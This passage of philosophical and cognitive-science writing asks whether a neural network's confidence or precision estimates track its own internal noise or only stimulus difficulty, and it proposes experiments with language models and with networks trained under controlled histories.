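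Because blur affects one image but noisy units affect every image that follows, a system that correctly traced its mistakes to its own noisy units should be less confident about the next image even if that image is perfectly clear. It should also choose a different remedy than it would for blur. Turning on a lamp, for example, helps in a dark room but does nothing for tiredness. If a system reliably chose the right remedy even when the two problems lowered its accuracy equally, something in it would have to distinguish them.

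The human experiments described here were not designed to separate the effects of internal noise from those of a harder stimulus. The secondary tasks that Nicholson and colleagues used did divert people's attention, but they were meant to interfere with mindreading. Cacioli's first study came closer. In one condition, he added noise to the network's activity while it settled and left the images unchanged. The probe's score fell from 0.753 without noise to 0.509 with the most noise, which is close to guessing. This shows that the probe's confidence became useless, but not whether it fell, as it should if the probe registers the network's own condition. The softmax output could not have registered the noise, because the network computes that output before settling begins.

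The simplest version with language models would be to put the same questions to two models that differ in which ones they can answer. A readout that follows a question's general difficulty should give similar results for both models, while one that follows the model's own state should differ on exactly the questions that only one model can answer. An experimenter could also add a single missing fact to a model and test whether its predicted accuracy rises for the question about that fact but not for similar questions.

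Even a clear result would not settle what the signal represents, as Perner's example of the hot room shows. But networks allow a control that is impossible with brains, because an experimenter can choose their entire history. Two networks of the same design could learn precision under different conditions. One would be trained on images that vary in noise, while the reliability of its own units stays constant. The other would be trained on images of constant quality, while the noise in its units varies. In the second network, using the precision estimate would have helped only because the estimate tracked the network's internal noise. On Shea's approach, there would then be no reason to say that the estimate represents fog.

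That result would rule out the weather as the explanation but would not quite establish metarepresentation. The precision estimate might represent only how erratically the units fire, which is a fact about the network's hardware. Shea's condition requires an estimate of how inaccurate the network's representations are, for example that its distance readings are usually wrong by about 2 metres. An experimenter could vary how much a given amount of noise in the units distorts the readings, and check whether the precision estimate follows the noise or the error in the readings.
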